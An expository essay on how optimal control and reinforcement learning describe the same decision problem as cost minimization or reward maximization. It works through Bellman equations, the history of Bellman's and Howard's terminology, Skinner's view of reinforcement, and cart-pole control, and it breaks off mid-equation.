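# Cost and Reward: The Vocabularies of Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning

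## One decision problem in two vocabularies

Optimal control and reinforcement learning both study how to choose a series of actions when each action affects what happens next. Optimal control is mainly the work of engineers, who use it to control aircraft, chemical plants and robots. Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that concentrates on programs that improve their choices through trial and error. The two fields share most of their mathematics but use different words. Control engineers usually say that a controller minimizes a cost, while reinforcement learning researchers usually say that an agent maximizes reward, a word psychologists also use when they study how animals learn. This choice of word may have changed what people expected their systems to do. The question has some practical importance because anyone who builds a learning system has to guess in advance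 how it will behave.

### The parts of the problem

As an example, a room with a heater can be at 18, 19 or 20 degrees. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the temperature. An *action* is something the decision maker can do, here running the heater for one step or leaving it off. The *transition* is the rule that determines the next state from the current state and the action. Heating adds one degree, and otherwise the temperature stays the same. At 20 degrees the heater stays off.

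The designer also assigns a number to each step. If the people in the room want 20 degrees and pay for their electricity, this number might be a penalty equal to the temperature's squared distance from 20, plus 0.5 if the heater runs. The *total* is the sum of these numbers over the whole run. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as "heat below 20, otherwise leave the heater off". Control engineers also call it a controller or a feedback law.

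Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, require the state to include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. If the heater needed two steps to warm up, the state would have to include whether the heater had just come on, as well as the temperature.

The cost or reward for one step is easy to confuse with the total. Powell, in *Notational conflicts in the RL literature*, complains that the usual model in reinforcement learning includes the one-step reward but leaves out the objective, which is to find the policy with the best total. When the room is at 18 degrees, a step costs 4 with the heater off and 4.5 with it on, so a controller that compared only one-step costs would never heat the room.

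### The Bellman equation and the change of sign

Write x for the state, u for the action, c(x,u) for the cost of one step and f(x,u) for the next state. Let J(x) be the *cost-to-go*, the smallest total that remains to be paid from state x onward. The Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, is

J(x) = min over u of [ c(x,u) + J(f(x,u)) ].

In this equation, the cost-to-go from the current state equals the cost of the current step plus the cost-to-go from wherever that step leads, when the action is chosen to minimize this sum. The equation rests on what Bellman called the principle of optimality. *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (Buchli, Farshidian et al., 2017) explains the principle with a route. If the best way from A to E runs through B, C and D, then the part from B onward is also the best way from B to E. One can therefore solve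 the problem by starting at the end and working backwards.

In the room example, the end state is 20 degrees. With the heater off, a step there costs nothing and the temperature stays at 20, so J(20) = 0. (This follows from defining J as the total future cost. The equation alone reduces to J(20) = J(20), which any number satisfies.) At 19, heating costs 1 + 0.5 and leads to 20, for a total of 1.5. Leaving the heater off costs 1 and leads back to 19, for a total of 1 + J(19), which cannot be the minimum because it exceeds J(19). So J(19) = 1.5. At 18, leaving the heater off is ruled out for the same reason, and heating costs 4 + 0.5 now and 1.5 later, so J(18) = 6.

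This procedure saves a great deal of work in larger problems because, as Buchli and colleagues note, the backward calculation grows only linearly with the number of steps, while a search over whole sequences of actions grows exponentially. The results also stay useful when something goes wrong. If somebody opens a window and the temperature drops from 20 to 18, the controller can look up 18 and continue without any record of how the room reached that temperature.

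For the reward version, let r(x,u) be the reward for one step and V(x) the *value* of a state, the largest total reward obtainable from it onward. Then

V(x) = max over u of [ r(x,u) + V(f(x,u)) ].

Let r = −c. Multiplying the cost equation by −1 makes the left side −J(x). Flipping the signs of a set of numbers turns the smallest into the largest, so the right side becomes the maximum over u of [ −c(x,u) − J(f(x,u)) ]. Replacing −c with r gives the equation for V, with −J in place of V. The definitions show more directly that V = −J, since the largest possible total of −c is minus the smallest possible total of c. The same action attains the minimum in one equation and the maximum in the other, so the policy does not change.

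| Temperature | Best action | Cost of the step | Cost-to-go J | Reward for the step | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | heat | 4.5 | 6 | −4.5 | −6 |
| 19 | heat | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 20 | off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most real problems involve chance, and many also discount the future. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2018) gives an equation for that case, which averages over the possible next states and multiplies future costs by a factor between 0 and 1, so that later costs count for less. Reversing the sign of every cost reverses the sign of the discounted average and leaves its size the same, so the equivalence is exact as long as nothing else changes. Conventions about added constants and about when a run ends can break it, as the later case of a robot with a goal shows.

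The rewards in the table are never positive, which is ordinary practice. Sutton and Barto describe a robot in a maze that receives −1 for every step before it escapes, and a can-collecting robot that receives −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. In the technical sense, a reward is just a number to add up and doesn't have to be pleasant.

### Translating between the fields

Bertsekas, who writes in the language of control, regrets that the two fields use different terms and lists equivalents for readers from either field. The most relevant entries are below, illustrated with the room example.

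| Reinforcement learning | Optimal control | In the heated room |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Controller or decision maker | The thermostat's program |
| Environment | System | The room and the heater |
| Action | Control | Heater on or off |
| Reward of a stage | Cost of a stage, with opposite sign | −4.5 against 4.5, when heating at 18 |
| Value of a state | Cost of a state (its cost-to-go), with opposite sign | −6 against 6, at 18 |
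| Planning | Solving the problem with a known mathematical model | Working backwards from 20 |
| Learning | Solving the problem without a model | Trying the heater and recording what follows |

Some of these lines change only a sign. The last two replace "planning" and "learning", words that also describe people, with the names of computations. An engineer who reads that a program "learned to heat the room" can substitute "solved the problem without a model" and lose no technical content.

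Actual usage is less tidy than any such list. Buchli and colleagues use "value function" for the cost-to-go and minimize it, so in their notes a high value is bad. Symbols differ too, with x standing for the state in control but for the decision in Powell's notation. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, list several names for the total over a run: "return" in reinforcement learning, −1 times cost in control theory, "fitness" in evolutionary algorithms and "utility" in utility theory. Someone could have built the same mathematics around any of these terms.

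Engineers speak of a controller, a plant (the system under control) and a control signal, where reinforcement learning speaks of an agent, an environment and an action. Sutton and Barto explain in a footnote that they chose the latter terms so that more readers would understand them. This choice does not imply that an agent has something inside it that a controller lacks, and the chapter's definition of an agent is fairly minimal. Whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily counts as part of its environment, which usually includes a robot's motors and sensors.

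The same rule places the calculation of reward outside the agent, even where it physically happens inside the machine, because the reward defines the task. Here the two vocabularies differ in more than sign. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows reward as an arrow from the environment to the agent, and what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis identifies goals with the maximization of "a received scalar signal". In the lecture notes of Buchli and colleagues, cost is a function that the designer applies to a whole path of states and actions, and the controller does not have to receive it. A thermostat that runs the finished policy for the room takes in temperatures but no costs. A program that learns by trial and error does need to receive costs or rewards while it learns, since it may know neither the cost function nor the effect of the heater. The learning problem, as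 well as the word "reward", therefore helps explain why reward is pictured as arriving from outside.

### Satisfaction, reinforcement and reward in psychology

Psychologists had already worried that the word "reward" implies a creature that wants things. Their worry complicates the natural suspicion that this idea came into reinforcement learning with the word.

Edward Thorndike, who studied how cats escape from boxes, stated the Law of Effect in *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911). Of several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur, and those followed by discomfort become less so. He defined satisfying and annoying states by behavior that an observer can check. An animal does nothing to avoid a satisfying state and often acts to attain and preserve it, while it commonly avoids and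 abandons an annoying one. Thorndike also denied that satisfiers must be good for the animal, and gave overeating and alcoholic intoxication as common examples of harmful satisfiers in humans.

B. F. Skinner, the best-known of the later behaviorists, thought even this concept was unnecessary. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; online edition, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), he describes a hungry pigeon in a box. The experimenter picks a height that the bird's head seldom reaches and opens a food tray whenever the head rises above it. Within a minute or two, the bird holds its head high almost all the time. Skinner argues that the barest description is that the experimenter made a consequence depend on a certain movement, and the movement then became more frequent. He refuses to say that the pigeon has learned that stretching its neck brings food.

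Skinner then takes up the theory that animals repeat an act because its results are pleasant or satisfying. If "pleasant" means that the animal approaches the thing or stays with it, then approaching and staying may themselves be effects of reinforcement, and the theory describes one fact twice. This objection fits Thorndike's definition closely, although the passage does not name him. If "pleasant" means what a person reports feeling, the reports are unreliable, and people sometimes call an event unpleasant when it demonstrably reinforces what they do. In the part of the book reprinted as *Empirical Law from Science and Human Behavior*, Skinner defines a reinforcing stimulus as one that reinforces. To test an event, an experimenter makes it depend on a response and observes whether the response becomes more frequent. Skinner says that classifying events by their effects is not circular,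 but that it would be circular to add that an event strengthens behavior *because* it is reinforcing.

This explains why Skinner disliked the everyday word "reward". In an essay on teaching animals, excerpted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 46* (2024), he introduces "reinforcement" as a term "less likely to be misunderstood". Another essay, excerpted in the Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 2* (2020), makes a grammatical distinction: "People are rewarded, but behavior is reinforced." Reinforcement therefore applies to a kind of act rather than to the person who performs it.

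The psychologist John Staddon objected to this correction in 1993, in a passage quoted in *Reward or Reinforce?*, an article from the consulting firm Aubrey Daniels International. He argued that researchers had no consensus on the process behind reinforcement, so insisting on that word over "reward", or simply over "food delivery", implied more precision than anyone had. He also thought that most behavior analysts knew the misleading associations of "reward" well enough to ignore them. If he was right, a technical community can use a loaded word for years with little harm, which is a reason not to infer people's beliefs too quickly from their vocabulary.

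A psychological word need not be mentalistic, that is, describe a system by what it wants, feels or believes. "Reinforcement" comes from the animal laboratory, and Skinner deliberately defined it without reference to any of these. But it cannot simply replace "reward" in the equations. A designer's +1 is a reward in reinforcement learning even if it never changes what the program does, but in that case it would not be a reinforcer by Skinner's test. The two terms differ even more when they are negative. A reward of −1 lowers the total, while a "negative reinforcer" in Skinner's sense is something like a loud noise, whose removal makes the preceding behavior more frequent.

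### Three meanings of "the reward"

When researchers say that a system maximizes reward, "reward" may mean the *specified objective*, which is the cost or reward function that the designer wrote down. It may instead mean the *training signal*, which is the numbers the learning algorithm actually receives, or the *optimization target*, which is whatever the trained system itself pursues, if it pursues anything.

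The first two can differ because of a simple fault. Suppose the room's thermometer reads one degree too high, and a learning program receives costs computed from those readings. When the room is at 19, the thermometer reads 20 and the program receives a cost of zero for leaving the heater off, so it will learn to stop there. By the designer's function, the room then incurs a cost of 1 at every step, while the program keeps receiving a perfect cost of zero.

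Designers also often make them differ on purpose by adding "shaping" rewards, extra numbers that serve as hints about how to do the task. Knox reports on a review of 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, 13 of which used shaping, for instance to keep a car near the center of its lane. Of the eight shaping papers that the review analyzed exhaustively, none explicitly separated the hints from the true reward. In such a paper, "the reward" is both the specified objective and a teaching aid, so a reader cannot tell how much of it the designers cared about for its own sake.

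The optimization target is harder to identify, because training can produce programs that work very differently. One program for the room might end up as a table with three entries: heat, heat, off. The table contains no cost and no prediction of cost. Another might store the cost function, predict the consequences of each action and pick the one with the lowest predicted total. Both programs come from the same objective and take the same actions in all three states, but only the second has an identifiable part that aims at low cost. Knowing that a system was trained with reward is therefore not enough to tell whether it pursues reward.

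Sutton and Barto write that "The agent always learns to maximize its reward." This can describe either the algorithm, which shifts the policy toward higher total reward, or the aims of the trained agent. Knox makes a similar distinction. In the familiar perspective, the agent pursues reward. In the other, a reward function only ranks policies by their expected total reward, and no learning is involved. Only the ranking translates perfectly into cost.

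Skinner's pigeons illustrate how much a training signal can differ from a target. He fed the birds every fifteen seconds regardless of what they were doing, and they took to hopping from foot to foot, bowing or turning sharply to one side. The food strengthened whatever movement came just before it, even though the movement hadn't caused the food to arrive. Skinner used "reinforcement" to mean this effect on behavior, without specifying what the bird wanted.

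To test directly whether the words change expectations, an experimenter could describe the same system to two groups of researchers, using "cost" with one group and "reward" with the other, and ask each to predict its behavior before seeing it run. Finding out whether anyone has done this would require a search of the experimental literature, which may well find nothing. The history of the two fields offers only comparative evidence, because nobody assigned the vocabularies at random. Engineers who spoke of cost often had a model of their system and calculated a policy from it, while many researchers who spoke of reward had no model and let a program learn a policy by trial and error. If the second group was more often surprised, either the word or the missing model could be the cause. The most useful comparisons are therefore those in which the words change but the mathematics stays nearly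 the same.

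## What Bellman and Howard called the quantity they optimized

Bellman invented dynamic programming, the method of solving the Bellman equation. Control engineers use it to minimize cost, but in his early papers Bellman mostly maximized. Ronald Howard, who developed the theory further at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a few years later, also maximized, and he called the quantity "reward", by which he meant money.

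### Return in Bellman's address

Bellman presented his method to the American Mathematical Society in September 1953, and the Society published the address in 1954 as *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*. The paper begins with practical problems, such as scheduling patients at a clinic, replacing factory machinery and stocking department stores. In each, someone makes a series of decisions that change the state of a system. Bellman calls a sequence of decisions a policy and what it yields the *return*. The classical approach is to compute the return of every feasible policy and then "maximize the return" over all of them.

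Bellman objects that this approach requires too much information, since a decision maker only needs to know what to do now in the current state. He therefore ends up using "policy" in its present sense, although he first defines it as a sequence.

His first example is an investment problem. An investor splits a sum x into two parts, y and x − y, which earn returns g(y) and h(x − y). Earning these returns uses up some of the money, so a fraction a of the first part and a fraction b of the second remain for the next round. If the investor splits 100 into 60 and 40, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, then 30 + 36 = 66 remains. The largest total return f(x) satisfies

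f(x) = max over y of [ g(y) + h(x − y) + f(ay + b(x − y)) ].

(Bellman writes a supremum, which allows for cases where no split quite attains the best total.) Earning today's return leaves the investor with less to invest tomorrow. The equation represents this expense as a smaller state, with no separate term for cost.

Bellman minimizes in a few places. In one example, he seeks the successive minima of an integral to solve a differential equation, and the integral does not represent a cost. In another, a "game of survival", two players gamble until one is ruined. Player A tries to maximize the probability that A ruins player B, and B tries to minimize it, so the same probability could be called A's reward or B's cost without changing its sign.

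### Two gold mines and a fragile machine

The best-known example in the address concerns two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, which hold amounts x and y of gold. The owner has one machine. Each time it is used in Anaconda, there is a probability p that it extracts a fraction r of the remaining gold and stays in working order. Otherwise it extracts nothing and breaks beyond repair. The corresponding numbers for Bonanza are q and s. Before each attempt, the owner chooses a mine, aiming to extract as much gold as possible, on average, before the machine breaks.

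Let f(x,y) be the expected amount under the best policy. Then

f(x,y) = max of { p[ rx + f((1−r)x, y) ], q[ sy + f(x, (1−s)y) ] }.

The first expression is for Anaconda. With probability p, the owner gains rx and continues with less gold in that mine; otherwise, the owner gains nothing more. The second expression is the same calculation for Bonanza.

Suppose each mine holds 100 kilograms of gold. The machine has a 90% chance of extracting a fifth of the gold in Anaconda and a 60% chance of extracting half the gold in Bonanza. The expected yield of the next attempt is 0.9 × 20 = 18 kilograms in Anaconda and 0.6 × 50 = 30 kilograms in Bonanza, so an owner who looked only one step ahead would choose Bonanza.

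A plan to make one attempt in each mine can start with either mine. Anaconda followed by Bonanza gives an expected 18 + 0.9 × 30 = 45 kilograms, because the second attempt takes place only if the machine survives the first. Bonanza followed by Anaconda gives 30 + 0.6 × 18 = 40.8. In both orders, the machine survives both attempts with probability 0.54, and if it does, 80 kilograms remain in Anaconda and 50 in Bonanza. The later possibilities are therefore the same, and starting with Anaconda is better by 4.2 kilograms.

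The same comparison with letters instead of numbers gives the general rule, which is to choose Anaconda when

prx/(1−p) > qsy/(1−q),

and Bonanza when the inequality is reversed. Bellman and Lehman (1953), in *A Functional Equation in the Theory of Dynamic Programming and Its Generalizations*, found the boundary between the two choices by this exchange of order, and then proved that the rule is optimal over the whole run. They interpret each side as the expected yield of an attempt divided by the probability that it ends the process. (The formula in Bellman's address divides by 1 − r and 1 − s instead, apparently a slip. In this example it would wrongly select Bonanza.)

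If the machine keeps surviving, the rule gives these choices:

| Successful attempts so far | Gold in Anaconda (kg) | Gold in Bonanza (kg) | Ratio for Anaconda | Ratio for Bonanza | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 180 | 75 | Anaconda |
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 144 | 75 | Anaconda |
| 2 | 64 | 100 | 115.2 | 75 | Anaconda |
| 3 | 51.2 | 100 | 92.2 | 75 | Anaconda |
| 4 | 41.0 | 100 | 73.7 | 75 | Bonanza |
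| 5 | 41.0 | 50 | 73.7 | 37.5 | Anaconda |

The owner works the safer mine until it is fairly depleted and only then risks the machine in Bonanza. Bellman warns that such a simple rule fails in more complicated problems, where the mathematicians Samuel Karlin and Harold Shapiro had found a counterexample.

The rule is much simpler than the function f, which generally has no simple formula. In a passage from his autobiography that Dreyfus included in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman recalls being intrigued that the solution was easiest to state as a decision, which he had never seen before. This helps explain why he gave so much attention to policies and relatively little to the name of the quantity they maximize.

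The gold mines also have a cost version. Let L(x,y) be the smallest expected amount of gold still in the ground when the machine breaks. Then

L(x,y) = min of { (1−p)(x+y) + pL((1−r)x, y), (1−q)(x+y) + qL(x, (1−s)y) }.

The owner loses nothing while the machine works and loses all the remaining gold when it breaks. The gold extracted and the gold abandoned always add up to the original 200 kilograms, so the policy that minimizes the gold abandoned also maximizes the gold extracted. Switching from the first description to the second therefore gives the owner no reason to send the machine to a different mine.

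In the original application, the mathematician also maximized a return, but it was bomb damage instead of gold. Bellman worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization funded mainly by the US Air Force. According to Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, the mining story was an unclassified stand-in for a study of nuclear attacks involving several strikes. The machine was a bomber carrying an atomic bomb, the mines were two targets, and the gold was the damage done to them. The machine extracted nothing when it broke because the Air Force's planners gave no credit for a bomb that came down short of its target.

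### The name "dynamic programming"

Bellman later said that he had also chosen the name "dynamic programming" with an outsider in mind. In his autobiography, he says that his first task at RAND in the autumn of 1950 was to find a name for multistage decision processes. Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, had a "pathological fear and hatred of the word, research", and Bellman assumed that he would like the word "mathematical" no better. To hide the fact that he was doing mathematics with Air Force money, Bellman chose "programming" to suggest planning, and "dynamic" partly because he thought that nobody could use it in a pejorative sense.

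The dates in this story do not fit. Charles Wilson became Secretary of Defense in January 1953, more than two years after the autumn Bellman describes. Bellman had already used the name in print by then, since the bibliography of his address lists a 1952 paper called "On the theory of dynamic programming". In the autobiography, published in 1984, he may have confused Wilson with an earlier official or remembered a later quarrel as the origin of the name.

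Bellman (1957) gives a more mundane explanation in the preface to *Dynamic Programming*, where he says he coined the term because "multi-stage decision processes" was a "somewhat formidable set of terms". This doesn't rule out the other motive, which he could hardly have admitted in a book that RAND sponsored while Wilson was still in office.

The word "programming" also needs less explanation than the story suggests, because, as Klein points out, the American military already used it for drawing up plans of action. The mathematician George Dantzig was working on what became linear programming for the Air Force in the late 1940s. "Planning" had awkward associations with communism and fascism. It is quite plausible that Bellman wanted a harmless name, though Wilson could not have been the reason in 1950.

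### Howard's rewards

A Markov process is a system that moves at random from one state to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Howard (1960) titled the second chapter of *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* "Markov Processes with Rewards", and in his introduction he describes the chapter as adding economic rewards.

One of the book's examples shows what a reward includes. A taxi driver works in three towns, A, B and C. In A and C he can cruise in the hope that someone hails him, drive to the nearest cab stand, or pull over and wait for a radio call. Town B has no radio service, so he has only the first two options there. Each option determines the probabilities that the next trip will end in A, B or C, and the reward, in units of money, for each possible trip. The reward is the income from the trip minus the necessary expenses, including the cost of cruising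 or driving to the stand.

If a trip pays $12 and the driver spent $4 on fuel to find the passenger, the driver subtracts that cost from the fare to get a reward of $8. To translate the problem into the language of control, one would reverse the sign of the reward and assign the trip a cost of −$8. The word "cost" would then mean both the $4 spent on fuel and the negative of the reward.

The driver has to consider where each trip will leave him as well as how much it pays. With the numbers in the example, driving to the cab stand in all three towns gives the highest average profit per trip.

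In a recollection first published in 1978, to which he added a note in 2002, Howard says the work behind the book grew out of a problem about mailing catalogs for the retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company. The model had about 50 states, with transitions each season. The reward for a transition was "simply the marginal profit from the transition less the cost of the catalogs mailed". Howard says the approach was feasible only because Sears already had an addressing system that could supply the transition probabilities.

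The best policy differed from the one Sears had been using. It also differed from the policy with the highest immediate return, because a mailing this season would affect the states of later seasons. With the gold mines, too, the larger immediate yield was the wrong choice. The analysts predicted that profitability would rise by a few percent, worth several million dollars a year. They tried the policy on a selected group of customers whose purchases Sears monitored carefully, and then on the full customer list, where the results closely matched the predictions.

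By Howard's account, the people who first used "reward" in this model got roughly what they expected. They had transition probabilities from actual customers and could test the policy on a small group before relying on it. Howard took part in the work but gave this account two decades later, and he thought the data were probably buried in company archives. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone expected a mailing policy to want profit.

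The work was confidential, so the 1960 book discusses taxi drivers and not catalogs. Howard says he would have liked to describe the original problem but could not. The calculations for Sears had used value iteration, which repeatedly improves estimates of the total reward until they give the best policy. Howard suspected that a more direct method existed, and after about six months he had developed policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves it.

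Bellman had already described a related idea, which he called approximation in policy space. Howard says that he did not know about it and was already writing his thesis in 1957, although his adviser may have known and influenced him indirectly. *Studies in discrete dynamic programming*, the thesis (Howard, 1958), has Bellman's name for the field in its title, so Howard evidently knew of the general method. But he used "reward" where Bellman had mostly written "return".

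Other mathematicians used different words for almost the same model. In Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, a decision maker observes a system, say once a day, chooses an action and receives an "immediate income". Brown, who recommends Howard's book, describes the same arrangement in similar sentences in *On the Iterative Method of Dynamic Programming on a Finite Space Discrete*, but calls the quantity an "immediate return". "Reward", "return" and "income" were interchangeable in this literature.

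The applications were commercial too. Howard's *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures* (1964) lists maintenance, replacement, marketing, finance and inventory control. A modern textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Markov Chains with Rewards*, still explains reward through corporate profits and portfolio performance, and adds that a reward can equally well represent a cost.

### Loss, error and cost

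The idea of cost was part of this mathematics before Bellman. According to Klein's history, two of the studies that anticipated his method began with a decision maker who wanted to use or lose as little of something as possible.

Pierre Massé, a French hydroelectric engineer, published the first in 1944. He had to decide how much water to release from reservoirs each month so that France would burn as little coal as possible, without knowing how much rain would fall or how much electricity people would need. His rule was to release more water if its marginal utility now exceeded the expected marginal value of keeping it. Although Massé was minimizing coal use, he stated his rule in terms of benefits.

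In the second study, from 1951, Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak worked on stocks of military spare parts for the US Office of Naval Research. They used the pattern of demand, the cost of reordering and a penalty for running out to calculate how far a stock should fall before someone reorders, and how high the order should then raise it.

A third source was statistics. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed sequential analysis, in which an inspector tests items from a batch one at a time and decides after each test whether to accept the batch, reject it or continue. His general theory of statistical decisions, published as a book in 1950, assigns each decision a *loss* that depends on what is actually true. The *risk* is the expected loss.

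Suppose deciding now carries an expected loss of 5, while one more test costs 1 and would reduce the expected loss to 3.5. The inspector should continue testing, because 1 + 3.5 is less than 5. This comparison has the form of a Bellman equation. Klein reports that Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick wrote recursive equations of this kind for Wald's problem at RAND in the summer of 1948, before Bellman began his work on multistage decisions. Blackwell later wrote of "immediate income", so at least one mathematician used both vocabularies.

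Another reason engineers minimized was to reduce error. In his wartime theory of prediction, published in 1949, Norbert Wiener chose the filter with the smallest mean-square error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true signal. In 1960, Rudolf Kalman applied a similar idea to controllers by minimizing a total of squared deviations and squared control effort. Engineers often call this total a performance index.

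Bellman came to control problems after he had developed his method for decisions under uncertainty, and he writes in his autobiography that he should have seen the application several years earlier. One problem that drew him in was bang-bang control, in which a controller uses a limited force to return a disturbed system to equilibrium as fast as possible, so the quantity to minimize is time. To move a cart quickly to a mark on the floor, for example, one pushes as hard as possible and then brakes as hard as possible. Klein dates Bellman's work on this to 1954, and *Dynamic programming and the computational solution of feedback design control problems* (Bellman, 1957) treats feedback control as a computational problem.

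It is harder to date when minimization became standard in control textbooks, but it was certainly the convention by the late 2010s, when Bertsekas and Buchli et al. used it. Minimization would suit control because a regulator has a desired state. An engineer can assign zero to that state and a positive number to any deviation, then minimize that number. A gold mine or a mail-order business has no such ideal state. Its natural zero is earning nothing, so the owner maximizes earnings.

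If this explanation is right, the choice of word partly reflects the kind of problem. People who say "cost" may then expect a system to settle simply because they usually work on problems that have a state to settle into.

### Money as a source of the word

Howard's reward was a sum of money, so a reader who learned the word from him could associate it with accounting rather than with animal experiments such as Thorndike's. "Cost" also has human associations, since people suffer losses and pay penalties. The contrast between a neutral "cost" and a psychological "reward" is therefore too simple. Reinforcement learning did not necessarily take the word from Howard, because researchers who built learning programs could also draw on the psychology of animal learning.

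In the economic examples, a person or company receives the reward, whereas in the usual picture of reinforcement learning the agent does. Bellman writes that "we" own the mines, and the gold goes to the owner whether or not the machine survives. Sears received the profit from the catalogs, and the mailing policy was only a rule for sending them out.

The taxi driver is an exception because he both chooses the actions and keeps the money. If a company replaced him with a program that learns from fares, the company would keep the money and the program would receive only a record of it. Calling both the money and the record "the reward" makes it easy to imagine that the program works for pay, as the driver does.

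## Balancing a pole as a control problem and as a learning problem

Howard's rewards were sums of money that someone earned. An engineer who wants a machine to balance a pole has no income to count, so must make up the numbers. In the standard version of the problem, a cart runs along a short, straight track and carries a pole on a hinge. The pole can fall left or right, and a motor can push the cart either way. The machine has to keep the pole up without driving the cart off the end of the track. Control engineers and the founders of modern reinforcement learning both solved this problem, but they penalized very different things.

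### The pole as a linear-quadratic regulator

The state consists of four quantities: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. Suppose the cart weighs 1 kilogram and rolls without friction, and the pole is a light rod 1 meter long with a 0.1-kilogram weight at the tip. The exact equations of motion contain the sine and cosine of the pole's angle θ from the vertical. When θ is small, its sine is almost equal to θ and its cosine is almost 1, so engineers *linearize* the equations by making these replacements. This gives

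acceleration of the cart = F − 0.98θ

angular acceleration of the pole = 10.78θ − F,

where F is the motor's force in newtons, θ is in radians, and everything counts as positive to the right. A pole that leans to the right accelerates to the right, and the only remedy is to drive the cart underneath it. At a lean of 0.1 radians, or nearly 6 degrees, the motor has to push to the right with more than 1.08 newtons to turn the pole back.

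Over one short time step, these equations take the form

next x = Ax + Bu,

where x is the list of four quantities, u is the force, and A and B are matrices, here fixed tables of numbers that follow from the masses, the length of the pole and the time step. The designer charges

c(x,u) = xᵀQx + uᵀRu

for each step. In the simplest case, this is a weighted sum of squares. Q contains one weight for each of the four quantities, and R is the weight on the squared force. Engineers call the resulting controller a *linear-quadratic regulator*, because the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the controller regulates the system, or holds it at a fixed state.

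For this problem, the Bellman equation has an exact solution. As Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, explain, the cost-to-go is also quadratic, J(x) = xᵀPx, and the best policy is linear, u = −Kx. The matrix P solves the algebraic Riccati equation,

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA,

and K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA. For the cart, K contains four numbers. The controller measures the four quantities, multiplies each by its number, adds up the results and reverses the sign to get the force.

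A one-dimensional example makes it easier to see where the Riccati equation comes from. Suppose a single deviation x doubles at every step unless a force corrects it, so that the next deviation is 2x + u, and let Q and R both equal 1. If the cost-to-go is Px², the Bellman equation becomes

Px² = min over u of [ x² + u² + P(2x + u)² ].

The expression in brackets is smallest when u = −2Px/(1 + P). Substituting this and dividing by x² gives P = 1 + 4P − 4P²/(1 + P), which simplifies to P² − 4P − 1 = 0. The positive solution is P = 4.24, so u = −1.62x, and each step leaves 38% of the deviation. If x starts at 1, the first step costs 1 + 1.62² = 3.62, and the cost-to-go drops by the same amount, from 4.24 to 0.62.

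The same thing happens with four quantities. Vernade and colleagues point out that the optimal cost-to-go is also a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from the target that never increases while the system runs. A control engineer who expects the pole to settle upright is therefore relying on a theorem, at least if the linear model is accurate.

The regulator can also produce moves that look clever. Suppose the pole is upright but the cart is to the left of center. The controller first pushes the cart further left, which tips the pole to the right, and then drives the cart right to catch it. Nobody programs this maneuver, since it follows from minimizing the total cost. Engineers call the initial move away from center an undershoot, though it could also be described as giving up some position now to gain more later.

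### Adjusting Q and R

The task does not determine how many newtons are worth one radian, so the designer has to choose. In the one-dimensional example, keeping Q at 1 and changing R gives these controllers:

| R, the weight on force | P | Feedback law | Deviation left after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.37 | u = −1.86x | 14% |
| 1 | 4.24 | u = −1.62x | 38% |
| 10 | 31.3 | u = −1.52x | 48% |

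However heavily R penalizes force, the controller always pushes with at least 1.5x, because an uncorrected deviation would keep doubling and eventually add more cost than any force. R affects how hard the controller pushes, but the push is always large enough to reduce the deviation.

With four quantities to weight, engineers often start from Bryson's rule, which divides each squared quantity by the square of the largest value they will accept. They compute K and simulate the response to a knock on the pole. If the cart wanders too far along the track, they raise the weight on its position, which usually makes the response more violent elsewhere. If the motor jerks, they raise R. They solve the Riccati equation again after each change until the response is acceptable. Multiplying Q and R by the same number changes the total cost but not the controller.

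In this kind of work, the engineer mainly uses the cost function as a convenient set of adjustable weights for getting an acceptable response. Someone who has just changed R from 1 to 10 because the motor was too noisy is unlikely to read the cost function as a description of what the machine wants.

### BOXES and the failure signal

In the 1960s, Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers approached the pole differently, with a program called BOXES that had no equations of motion. *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars* (Politis and Licata, 1983) describes a simple form of it. The designer divides the range of each of the four quantities into a few intervals, and each combination of intervals is a box. Each box holds one instruction, to push left or right with a fixed force, and the program initially picks this instruction at random.

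When the state enters a box, the program follows that box's instruction and starts its clock. The clocks run until the pole falls too far or the cart reaches the end of the track. After the first run, the program reverses the instruction in every box the state entered. From then on, it keeps whichever instruction in each box gave the longer time before failure.

According to Politis and Licata, a version of BOXES that Andrew Barto simulated lasted about 4,000 steps on average after about 100 runs. But the program learned more slowly as it improved, because it changed its instructions only after failures, which became rarer.

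Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, kept the boxes, 162 in all, but replaced the clocks with two adaptive elements, simple units loosely modeled on nerve cells. The only information about the task was a failure signal r, which was −1 when the pole or the cart exceeded its limits and 0 at every other step.

The first unit, the *associative search element*, chooses the action. It has a weight w for each box. If the weight for the current box plus some random noise is at least zero, the output y is +1 and the motor pushes right. Otherwise, y is −1 and the motor pushes left. The element also keeps an *eligibility* e for each box, a fading record of what it recently did there:

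new e = βe + (1 − β)yb,

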